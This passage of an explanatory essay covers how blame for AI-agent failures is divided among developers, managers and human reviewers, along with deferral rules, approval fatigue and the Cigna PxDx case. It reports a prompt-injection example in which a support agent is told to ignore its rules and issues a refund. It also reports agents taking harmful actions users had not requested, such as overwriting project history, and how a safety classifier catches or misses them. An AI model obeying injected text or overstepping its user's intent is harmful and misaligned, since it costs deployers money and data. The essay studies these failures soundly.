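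| Time to phone, but the clerk would not have done so | 1/2 (1) | 0 (0) | 1/2 (1) |

The first two rows differ only in what the clerk would have done with more time. Nobody can observe that directly, but someone may have recorded how often the clerk phoned suppliers on quiet days. Without that record, an investigator cannot tell whether the clerk's share is 1/6 or zero. The manager's share falls from 1/2 to 1/6 if the investigator decides that the clerk would not have phoned, so a manager who writes the incident report has a reason to describe the clerk as careless.

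Adding parties makes the calculation much longer. Three faults have eight possible combinations, but twenty have more than a million. *MACIE* (2025), which applies the Shapley value to groups of AI agents, therefore estimates the shares from a random sample of combinations.

### What each party expected

A party's degree of responsibility does not depend on what it knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should expect to have, given its beliefs before it acted. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

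Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of acting differently. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, few people would blame Bob for Tom's death, even though Bob could certainly have prevented it. Their formula compares what a person did with an alternative:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

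Here δ is how much more likely the harm was, by the person's own estimate, than it would have been under the alternative. The extra cost is what the alternative would have cost beyond the action taken, or 0 if it would have cost less. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the smaller it is, the more the extra cost reduces blame. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the highest result counts.

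Suppose the clerk's training included a warning that one in twenty account changes requested by email is fraudulent, and the summary reported such a change. Phoning would have cut the risk of a loss by 0.05. If the call takes 12 minutes and N is 60 minutes, the clerk's blameworthiness is 0.05 × 48/60, or 0.04. Now suppose the clerk saw only "supplier record updated this week" and had good reason to put the risk at one in 10,000. The clerk's blameworthiness for the same omission is then 0.00008.

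The estimate can differ from the one the person actually made. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the doctor would have assigned after reading them. A clerk who ignored the training therefore cannot rely on the lower estimate.

The manager's decision covers many more payments. At 120 approvals a day, the clerk handles about 30,000 payments in a working year. If one in 10,000 is fraudulent, the chance of at least one fraud is about 95%. A manager who knows this, and knows that a lighter quota would let clerks catch such frauds, starts from a δ of 0.95. Hiring a second clerk costs far more than a phone call, which lowers the result, but the manager's starting figure is still thousands of times higher than that of the clerk who saw only the vague phrase. The two figures describe different outcomes, a loss on one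 payment and a loss at some point in the year, because the clerk decides about one payment and the manager about all of them.

The formula has the same weakness as the but-for test. If the manager was sure the clerk would never phone, and the clerk was sure there would never be time, each could expect to make no difference, so each gets a score of 0. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a hundred fishermen who each expect the others to overfish and together wipe out the fish in their lake. To solve this problem, Friedenberg and Halpern first work out the group's blameworthiness, taking into account how hard it would have been for the members to coordinate, and then divide it among the members using the Shapley value.

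How much blame the clerk and the manager deserve then depends largely on how easily they could have discussed the quota. They deserve more if the office holds a weekly meeting where clerks can say that they have no time to phone, and less if the clerk works for an outside agency and has never met the manager. Blame within a group also depends on how hard it would have been for each member to act differently. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven votes down a bill that all of its members want to pass. Two members who voted no have the same beliefs, but one would have found it four times as hard to switch. That member's blameworthiness is 0.073, compared with 0.120 for the other.

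### How much a reviewer changes in general

A company may also want to know, before anything goes wrong, whether its reviewers have any influence. Douer and Meyer (2018) argue in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that 1/(k + 1) is little help here, because it applies to one known set of actions and ignores chance. Their own measure averages over many decisions and uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit if both are equally likely and 0 if the result is certain.

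Let Y be the system's recommendation and X the reviewer's decision. In the simplest case, where the reviewer has the final say, the reviewer's responsibility is

H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the reviewer's decision, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known. H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the two together. The result is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the decision and 1 if it has no bearing on it.

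For example, an agent might recommend paying half of all invoices and holding the other half. A clerk who always follows the recommendation has 0% responsibility, and one who decides independently of it has 100%. If a clerk departs from the recommendation one time in ten, whether it is to pay or to hold, the entropy of the clerk's decisions, H(X), is 1 bit, and the entropy that remains once the recommendation is known, H(X|Y), is 0.47 bits. The clerk's responsibility is H(X|Y) divided by H(X), or 47%.

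Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors who judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective, with a red or green light from a classification system to help them. Half of the students had a harder task because their good and defective items were more alike in length. Each student worked with two systems. The more accurate one flagged 87% of defective items and wrongly flagged 13% of good ones, and the less accurate one flagged 69% and 31%, respectively.

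| Student | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions assume that people make the best possible use of the system, and most came fairly close. But the less accurate students with the accurate system relied on their own judgement far more than they should have, and would have done better by following the light. Greater human responsibility, in this sense, meant worse decisions, so a company that tried to maximise human responsibility could end up with more errors.

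Across this experiment and a second one, the predictions correlated strongly with both the measured values and the students' own ratings of their responsibility. But judging rectangles is much simpler than checking a supplier. Douer and Meyer demonstrate how to apply the measure in *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), but they call their analysis an initial step and leave more complex automation to later work. The measure also assumes that the people, the system and their surroundings behave consistently over time, which is unlikely in an office targeted by fraudsters who keep changing their methods.

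The measure also has a more basic problem, which is that it ignores whether the reviewer is right. A clerk who checks every payment carefully and agrees with an excellent agent scores 0, the same as a clerk who approves every recommendation without reading it. A clerk who overrides one recommendation in ten at random can score the same 47% as one who overrides only the mistakes. A low score means that the reviewer seldom changes the result, which could be because the reviewer isn't really checking or because the agent is good.

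The result also depends on what counts as the system's output, Y. The accounts agent always asks the clerk to approve, so its recommendation never varies. If Y is only the recommendation, knowing it removes no uncertainty about the outcome, and a clerk who refuses even a few payments gets a responsibility score of 100%. Douer and Meyer's general formula avoids this problem by also including the information the system gathers and how the system analyses it. Under that formula, the clerk's score falls if the refusals mostly follow the wording of the agent's summaries.

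### When one decision follows another

A reviewer usually responds to what an agent has already done, and may have learned to compensate for its faults. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) measure harm as the gap between how well a group performed and how well it could have performed, and divide that gap among its members. They show that using the Shapley value to divide it can penalise a member for compensating for another's faults.

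Under the Shapley value, a clerk can get more blame for making the better decision. Suppose the agent has handled a doubtful payment badly, so that approving it carries an expected loss of £15. A phone call would prevent the loss but costs £10 of the clerk's time, so a clerk who phones saves the company £5. The Shapley value averages the clerk's blame in two cases, one with the agent as it is and one with a perfect agent. A clerk who phones gets £0 in the first case, because phoning was the best choice, and £10 in the second, because the call would be unnecessary. The average is £5. A clerk who does not phone gets £5 in the first case and £0 in the second, an average of £2.50, or half the blame of the clerk who phones.

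Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same kind of problem in a simulation in which one agent moved around a grid and a second could override it for a penalty. The second agent's Shapley blame was not at its lowest when it correctly estimated the first agent's reliability. They also proved that no method can avoid the problem while keeping three other desirable properties: the shares add up to the whole gap, parties who contribute equally get equal blame, and parties who make no difference get none. Their own method partially guarantees that better conduct will not increase blame, but it assigns less blame in total. A company that scores its reviewers with Shapley values should check that the scores do not discourage them from phoning.

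They also consider how to assign blame when the evidence is incomplete. In their simulations, estimating how everyone behaved and calculating blame from those estimates typically gave an agent too much. The alternative is to give each party the lowest share consistent with the evidence, a principle they name after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer.

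If nobody knows whether the clerk would have phoned given time, either of the first two rows in the table of shares could be correct. If each party is assigned the lower of its two Shapley shares, the summary gets 1/2, the quota 1/6 and the clerk 0. That leaves one third of the harm unassigned, and it seems right for the company to bear it because it failed to keep the evidence.

Chance can also leave part of a harm unassigned. Mu and Najib imagine two self-driving cars that meet at a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop the first car 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time, so even if both had braked, there would still have been a 12% chance of a crash. The cars therefore share responsibility for only the remaining 88%. The first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because braking was more likely to stop the first. Similarly,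 if a phone call to the supplier would catch only some frauds, the clerk and the manager should answer only for how much the call would have reduced the chance of the fraud succeeding.

Another approach, from *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) by Triantafyllou and others, separates the effect an action has through other agents' later actions from the rest of its effect. Nearly all of the summary's effect on the payment passed through the clerk's approval. This explains why the approval looks so important afterwards, but it does not settle who should be held responsible for the payment.

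### Finding the step that failed

An agent may take dozens of steps before it asks for approval, and its developer needs to know which one to fix. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the decision made one step earlier, although it is the easiest step to blame.

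A language model can read the log and try to identify the faulty step. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, the best original method of this kind found the right step only about 14% of the time, according to Shah. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones may do much better.

Shah's tool tests a step by returning to it, letting the agent choose again in exactly the same situation, running the rest of the task many times, and recording how often the failure recurs. Going back to an early step also gives the agent a fresh chance at every later one, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, because after that the failure is more or less inevitable.

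For failures that need two mistakes together, the tool uses Shapley values. Shah tested it on an artificial case with a known answer, in which two steps jointly caused a failure and a third was irrelevant. The tool assigned the steps 0.44, 0.45 and approximately 0, and the total of 0.909 was almost exactly the correct 0.91. This shows that the arithmetic works, but real agents are harder to test. Models can give different answers to the same input, and testers can't repeat a real payment a hundred times, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools.

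Applying the method to a handoff brings back the original problem. If the clerk's approval counts as a step, and a clerk in that situation would sometimes refuse, then the approval is the latest step that makes a difference, and the rule selects the last human, just as a careless investigator would. It selects the agent only if clerks would almost always approve a payment based on that summary. The company cannot rerun the decision with the same clerk, who now knows about the fraud, but it could show the same request to other clerks under the same quota and count how many refuse.

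### How the choice of model changes the answer

Every calculation so far depends on someone's list of what went wrong. That list can be checked against the five groups into which Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human oversight: the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands. Only one of the five is the reviewer's failure. The three faults listed for the payment cover the interface, the workflow and the person, but leave out the machine, which accepted new bank details from an email.

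That fault belongs in the calculation as much as the summary does, because the company would not have lost the money without it. With it included, the email route and the summary get 5/12 each, and the quota and the clerk get 1/12 each. Both of the larger faults belong to the developer, so its total rises from 2/3 to 5/6. But if the investigator treats everything the developer did as a single fault, its share is 2/3 again. The events are the same in both versions, so a party's share can change just because of how finely someone divides up its conduct.

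The order of events can also matter. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a simple model that records only who threw, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In a fuller model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0.

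The clerk might be in Billy's position. Perhaps the clerk glanced at the queue and saw there was no time to phone, so the question of being willing to never came up. A model that includes this detail raises the quota's degree from 1/2 to 1 and lowers the clerk's from 1/2 to 0.

Even this depends on which imaginary situations the investigator allows. To give Suzy a degree of 1, the fuller model has to include a case in which she does not throw and Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws and misses. If the investigator rules that out as unreasonable, Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. Ruling out the matching case for the quota, in which an unwilling clerk has time to phone and does so, would return the quota's degree to 1/2 as well. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes this choice explicit by ranking situations by how normal they are, so Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on the ranking.

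What counts as normal also determines what each party's conduct is compared with, and arithmetic cannot settle which comparison is fair. If the only realistic alternative to 120 approvals a day was 100, the clerk would still have had less than five minutes for each payment. Nobody could have made a 12-minute call under either quota, so the quota's share and the clerk's share both fall to 0, and the summary has the whole share. If the alternative was a quota that left time for calls, the manager's choice of quota counts again.

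A causal share does not measure fault. If we add the fraudster's email to the original three faults, the fraudster and the summary get 5/12 each, because the loss could not have happened without both, even though deliberate theft is worse than a vague summary. Chockler and Halpern leave intentions out of their definitions on purpose, and Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

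Legal liability also depends on more than each party's causal share. Friedenberg and Halpern note that a court may consider how far each party departed from the legal norm. Where defendants are jointly and severally liable, the injured party can recover the whole loss from any one of them, and that defendant must then try to recover the others' portions. A party with a small share may therefore pay for the whole loss if the others have no money or cannot be found.

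## When the agent should escalate, and how much one reviewer can check

The clerk's workload depends on which payments the accounts agent escalates. If it escalates too few, frauds go through unreviewed. Escalating too many also lets frauds through, because the clerk cannot check every payment carefully, and those frauds are recorded as the clerk's approvals. Developers mostly choose between fixed rules, confidence thresholds and learned deferral, in which a model learns to escalate the cases a person would handle better.

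### Fixed rules

A fixed rule requires approval for certain types of action, however confident the agent is. Most such rules cover actions that are hard or impossible to undo. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, give the examples of making a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email outside the company. They argue that these need stricter controls than drafting an email or flagging a database entry, which are easy to reverse.

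Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" that sorts actions in this way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files freely, and can edit files within the project because the programmer can review those edits later. A separate AI model, called a classifier, checks riskier actions such as running commands. It has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion of stored data and changes to shared systems.

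Fixed rules are easy to explain beforehand and to check afterwards, but they work only if they pick out the right actions. The manager's £10,000 rule is based on how much a bad payment would cost but not how likely it is, so the clerk sees every large payment, even to suppliers whose details have not changed in ten years. The rule also brings the clerk in too late. The best time for a phone call to check the supplier's new bank details was two days before the payment, when the agent replaced the old ones without asking anyone.

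### Confidence thresholds

With a confidence threshold, the agent estimates how likely it is to be right and escalates when the estimate is too low. The usual version, known as Chow's rule, dates from 1970. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and asking a person costs c. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the agent should escalate when

1 − p > c

The agent should act alone only if its confidence is at least 1 − c (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*).

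Suppose a clerk takes six minutes to check a payment, at a cost of £3. Checking a £48,000 payment is worthwhile if the chance of losing the money is above 3/48,000, or 1 in 16,000. For a £500 payment, the chance has to be above 3/500, or about 1 in 167. A sensible rule for escalating payments therefore depends on both the amount and the agent's confidence.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that Chow's rule assumes the second decision-maker is always right. The rule also needs a reliable measure of confidence. A common way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how many answers agree. But Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) warn in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that strong agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. Fraud makes this worse, because a deceived agent may still be confident.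 The invoice matched the purchase order and the supplier was known, so the accounts agent could have given the same wrong answer every time.

### Learned deferral

An unsure agent gains nothing by escalating to a person who is even more likely to be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag's rule therefore compares the two. The agent should escalate a case when

P(agent is right) ≤ P(person is right)

Suppose the agent is 70% likely to classify an invoice correctly. It should keep the invoice if the clerk would be right only 60% of the time, and escalate it if the clerk would be right 85% of the time. This rule treats all mistakes as equally serious and includes no penalty for asking the clerk, though Mozannar and Sontag show how to add one.

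To learn when to escalate, a model needs past cases that include both the correct answer and the person's decision. Mozannar and Sontag add "escalate" to the model's possible answers. During training, the model scores well for giving the correct answer and, on cases the person got right, also for escalating. The model can learn this without having all the person's information. For example, it can learn that clerks do well on cases where a phone call helps, even though it cannot recognise a supplier's voice on the phone.

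Researchers disagree about whether the model should learn to answer and to escalate at the same time. Mozannar and Sontag favour this because the model can then concentrate on the cases it will keep. In their example, a simple model that handles two very different groups of cases does badly on both, but it can do well on one if it leaves the other to an expert. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that such a model will be worst at the cases it normally passes on, which it has to handle anyway if the experts are away. This is a serious risk for an accounts office whose only clerk will sometimes be ill.

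The training records can also mislead. If clerks had twelve minutes per payment when the company collected the data, the model will learn that they are good at spotting false bank details. It will then send those cases to clerks even if they now have only four minutes per payment.

### Deferral when reviewers are busy

If one reviewer is better than the model and all the other reviewers, a rule that ignores workload sends every case to that person. Alves and colleagues designed a system, DeCCaF, to avoid this. One model estimates the right answer, and another estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right. The system then assigns cases to minimize expected mistakes without giving any reviewer more than a set number of cases. It can also give some mistakes more weight, so that missing a fraud counts for more than delaying an honest payment.

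In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. Alves and colleagues simulated the analysts because large datasets with several people's decisions are scarce and expensive to produce. The tests therefore could not show whether real analysts stay accurate up to their workload limit. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most research on deferral still involves one model and one person, and sets the deferral rule in advance from past data.

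Saketos and colleagues instead let the threshold change with the reviewer's backlog. In simplified notation, the agent escalates when

e × (1 − h) > r + q

Here e is the cost of a mistake, h is the chance that the agent is right given its confidence, r is the cost of the review, and q is the expected extra cost of adding one more case to the queue. If a mistake costs £500, a review costs £3 and the queue is empty, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 99.4% likely to be right. If a backlog raises q to £7, the threshold falls to 98%. Once the queue is full, the agent cannot escalate.

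The agent learns whether it was right only about the cases it escalates. If it becomes too confident about one type of case, it stops escalating those cases and never discovers its mistake. Saketos and colleagues deal with this by having the agent assume the worst about any type of case it has little evidence on, so it escalates more at the start. But they assume reviewers are always right, when a long queue may make them careless.

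On a busy afternoon, the agent handles more payments by itself under their rule, whereas in the clerk's office, the clerk checks each payment less thoroughly. Fraudulent payments can get through either way, but only the clerk's office will have a record of a person approving them.

### Who chooses the threshold

All of these methods rely on choices that somebody has to make, usually long before the reviewer sees a case.

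| Trigger | What someone has to choose | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Which actions need approval | The developer sets a default and the deployer can change it |
| Confidence threshold | The cost of a mistake compared with the cost of a review | The deployer |
| Learned deferral | Whose past decisions to learn from, and how readily to escalate | The developer, using the deployer's records |
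| Deferral with limited capacity | Each reviewer's maximum workload, and the cost of a delay | The deployer |

A manager who puts the cost of a mistake at £500 and the cost of a review at £3 has decided that a payment with a 1-in-200 chance of a mistake is not worth a clerk's time. That may be a reasonable decision, but the manager has to answer for it when one of the unreviewed payments goes wrong. A manager who escalates everything above £10,000 has decided how many payments the clerk will receive, and shares responsibility for what the clerk misses as a result.

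In Claude Code, Anthropic writes the classifier's basic instructions, and customers can edit which systems it trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it allows. Individual users can also grant standing permissions for commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had done so, and that most of these permissions were very broad. A user who grants a standing permission shares responsibility for what the agent does with it, and so does a developer whose constant approval requests made the permission attractive.

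### How much one reviewer can check

Consider a busier office, where the agent escalates 200 payments to one clerk in a seven-hour shift and a proper check takes an average of six minutes. The clerk can properly check 70 of them, or 35%. Suppose the clerk catches 90% of frauds with a proper check and 5% without one. If frauds are spread evenly across the payments, the share caught is

0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.3475

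or about 35%. Out of every 100 frauds, about 65 get through. About 62 of those are among the payments that the clerk had no time to check, which is 95% of the misses. Only three or four get through because the clerk checked properly and still missed them.

A proper check would still have missed some of the 62 frauds, so the schedule did not cause all the misses. With three clerks, the office could check every payment, and 10 frauds in 100 would get through instead of 65. Understaffing therefore accounts for about 85% of the misses.

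The clerk could also divide the time equally, at about two minutes per payment. If a check cut to a third of its length is a third as effective, the clerk still catches about 35%. But if two minutes is too short to open the file or reach the supplier, the clerk catches only about 5%.

Choosing more carefully which payments the clerk checks would help far more. Suppose the 70 payments the agent rated riskiest included 80% of the frauds. A clerk who checked only those 70 would catch 72% of all frauds, about twice as many as before. The other 130 payments would go out without a person's approval.

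These figures are invented, and a real office would have to measure its own. Tomašev and colleagues compare the problem to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They argue that companies need to know how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many mistakes, and that this number depends on the task.

### When approval becomes a ritual

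*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) analyzes reviewer overload by comparing the rate G at which decisions arrive for approval with the rate H at which a person can properly verify them. When G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand each decision and answer for it. As G rises above H, the reviewer has less time for each one. Once G exceeds H multiplied by some threshold τ, the reviewer has too little time to understand any single decision and approves or refuses without understanding it, which the paper calls ritual review.

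In the busier office, G is about 29 payments an hour and H is 10, a ratio of nearly 3. Whether that is above the threshold depends on τ, which varies with the complexity of the decisions, the reviewer's expertise and the tools available.

Romanchuk and Bondar assume that agents can produce more decisions than any fixed number of people can verify, and that a person must formally approve each one. They also assume that the organisation puts speed before careful checking and assigns authority one decision at a time, with nobody responsible for a whole batch. They limit their claim to decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences or could not be reversed, including payments.

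They also argue that extra automatic checks can make the problem worse. A programmer who sees that a change has passed all its tests may approve it without reading the code. Adding tests gives the programmer more reassuring results to look at, but no extra time to look at anything else. In the accounts office, a result such as "invoice matches purchase order" can have the same effect. Over time, reviewers may stop opening the original documents, which reduces H even if their hours stay the same.

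Romanchuk and Bondar present no data and say their claim needs none. They are right that for any fixed H, a large enough G will overwhelm it, but a company cannot learn from this whether its own reviewers are overwhelmed. They also say the change to ritual review is sudden, which is a claim about how people behave and needs evidence.

They call the result a responsibility vacuum, in which a decision has taken effect but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. This may be true of a single payment. But the manager had the authority to set the workload and could work out its effects with the arithmetic above, so the manager can still answer for the workload.

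### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code customers, it published data on how people respond to approval requests. The data supported its decision, and the company benefits when customers leave its agents running longer. People approved 97% of requests to take a single action in ordinary use, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

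Most requests are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people had stopped reading them. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect.

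The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

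Testers approved 83% of dangerous commands even near the start, which fatigue from earlier requests cannot explain, so limiting the number of requests would not be enough to make this kind of review reliable. The testers may have approved so many partly because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A programmer protecting a company's customer records might be more careful.

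The classifier's 89% also has to be weighed against how often it blocks harmless actions, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its staff, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. It did less well on 52 cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing about nine of them (17%). That sample is small, but the cases were real mistakes by an agent rather than planted commands.

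Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting production data, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

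### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have a longer record of people clicking past warnings. Prescribing software alerts a doctor when, for example, two drugs may interact dangerously, but the doctor can override the alert and prescribe them anyway. Although the doctor is then disagreeing with the machine, and a clerk who approves a payment is agreeing with it, carrying on is usually the quickest response for both.

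Override rates for medical alerts are often very high. Doctors at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022). A review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

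A high override rate can therefore mean that the doctors are careless or that the alerts are poor. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. In 34 of the 158 judged inappropriate, the drugs put the patient at greater risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal reaction.

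*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns managers not to treat an override as proof of fatigue or unsafe care, because the alert may have been a duplicate or the doctor may have known of an exception. It recommends that they also track response times, the reasons for overrides and what happened to patients. The same caution applies to a clerk who approves 99% of payments. If 99.9% of payments are genuine, that clerk may be refusing too many genuine ones. A manager would learn more by adding a few harmless test cases to the queue and counting how many the clerks catch.

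If clerks miss the test cases, the remedy depends on the reason. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may have too much work and too many uninformative alerts, or they may stop noticing an alert because they have seen it so often. Hiring another clerk would help with overload but might do little about a phrase like "supplier record updated this week", which every clerk will soon learn to ignore.

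### Fewer, larger questions

The difference between plans and single actions in Claude Code suggests that companies should ask people fewer but more important questions. A programmer can judge whether a plan makes sense, but may not know what one command among hundreds will do. The evidence is indirect, because people often reject a plan when they want something done differently, not because it is dangerous, and Anthropic did not test whether they notice more dangers in plans than in single actions.

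Larger questions are also risky because one careless answer affects more actions. If the accounts agent asked each morning for permission to pay every invoice due that day, the clerk would have only one request but no better chance of spotting the fraud. A plan also cannot account for something the agent discovers later, such as an email with new bank details.

The agent would do better to ask the clerk whether to replace this supplier's bank details on the basis of this email. If the office receives six such requests a day and each call takes twelve minutes, the clerk could phone all six suppliers in 72 minutes. Most of the payments could then go out without approval, because someone would already have checked where the money was going. How the screen presents the question would still matter, but the clerk would have time to answer it.

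### Whether to remove the reviewer

If an automatic check catches far more than a person does, perhaps the company should remove the person. In Anthropic's experiment, adding the testers' refusals to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. A reviewer who adds so little may mainly absorb blame, as the human drivers did in the driving experiments. Removing the reviewer could protect them from that blame, as it largely protected the nurse in the hospital experiment.

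But the experiment compared auto mode with people clicking through routine requests, not with careful reviewers. Anthropic accepts that a customer who carefully checks every action might be worse off with auto mode, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A classifier can also lack important information. Claude Code's does not receive the agent's search results, because hostile text in them might mislead it, so it cannot always tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up.

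The case for keeping a human reviewer is strongest when the reviewer can find out something the system cannot. The clerk can phone the supplier on a number already in the files, and no analysis of the email can replace that call. If the clerk has no time to call, most of that advantage is gone, and the company might as well rely on an automatic check and admit it.

Some systems run without a reviewer until something goes wrong. Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session. The user then takes over at a difficult moment, perhaps after not watching for hours, as the pilots of Flight 447 did when the autopilot disconnected. The user needs an account of what the agent has tried and enough time to understand it.

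Somebody also has to answer for automatic approvals, since a classifier cannot. The developer should answer for the classifier's error rate and default settings, and for what it told customers about the errors. The deployer should answer for using the classifier on a particular task and for any exceptions it added. Romanchuk and Bondar list this arrangement, in which the organisation accepts liability for what the system does, as one option, but they warn that the legal rules for it are largely undeveloped.

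The user could still become the last human to blame. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had missed and found that it had usually identified the danger but misclassified the user's instruction as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to the code, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user's instruction is vague, but the agent chooses the dangerous method and the classifier approves it.

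### Sign-offs on insurance denials at Cigna

A company can also keep the reviewer but make the approval almost automatic. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared patients' diagnoses with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for them, and flagged any mismatch. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna had used the system for more than a decade, so it was not an AI agent, but the doctors were in a similar position to the clerk.

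At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes each. A former executive who helped design the system told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared these cases. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

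Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this condition because doctors operated it. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that, under the plan's plain language, an algorithm could not make the decision even if a medical director "pushes the button". He added that doctors could not even oversee the algorithm if they spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged.

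At that stage Drozd had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna did. He dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits and found that PxDx had not processed the requests of three of the six plaintiffs. He let other plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California law. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

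The patients sued the company rather than the doctors who signed the denials, and the doctors' signatures did not get the case dismissed. The same reasoning might help a clerk who had no time to check a payment, since the company could not easily claim that the clerk had really made the decision. But Drozd relied on the wording of the plans and on a California law that requires a qualified professional to decide, and an accounts office may have made no such promise about its clerk.

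The case has not reached trial. Another plaintiff withdrew on 12 August 2026, leaving two, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Twelve days later, their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients and that Cigna respond in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

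## What the reviewer is shown and what the reviewer can do

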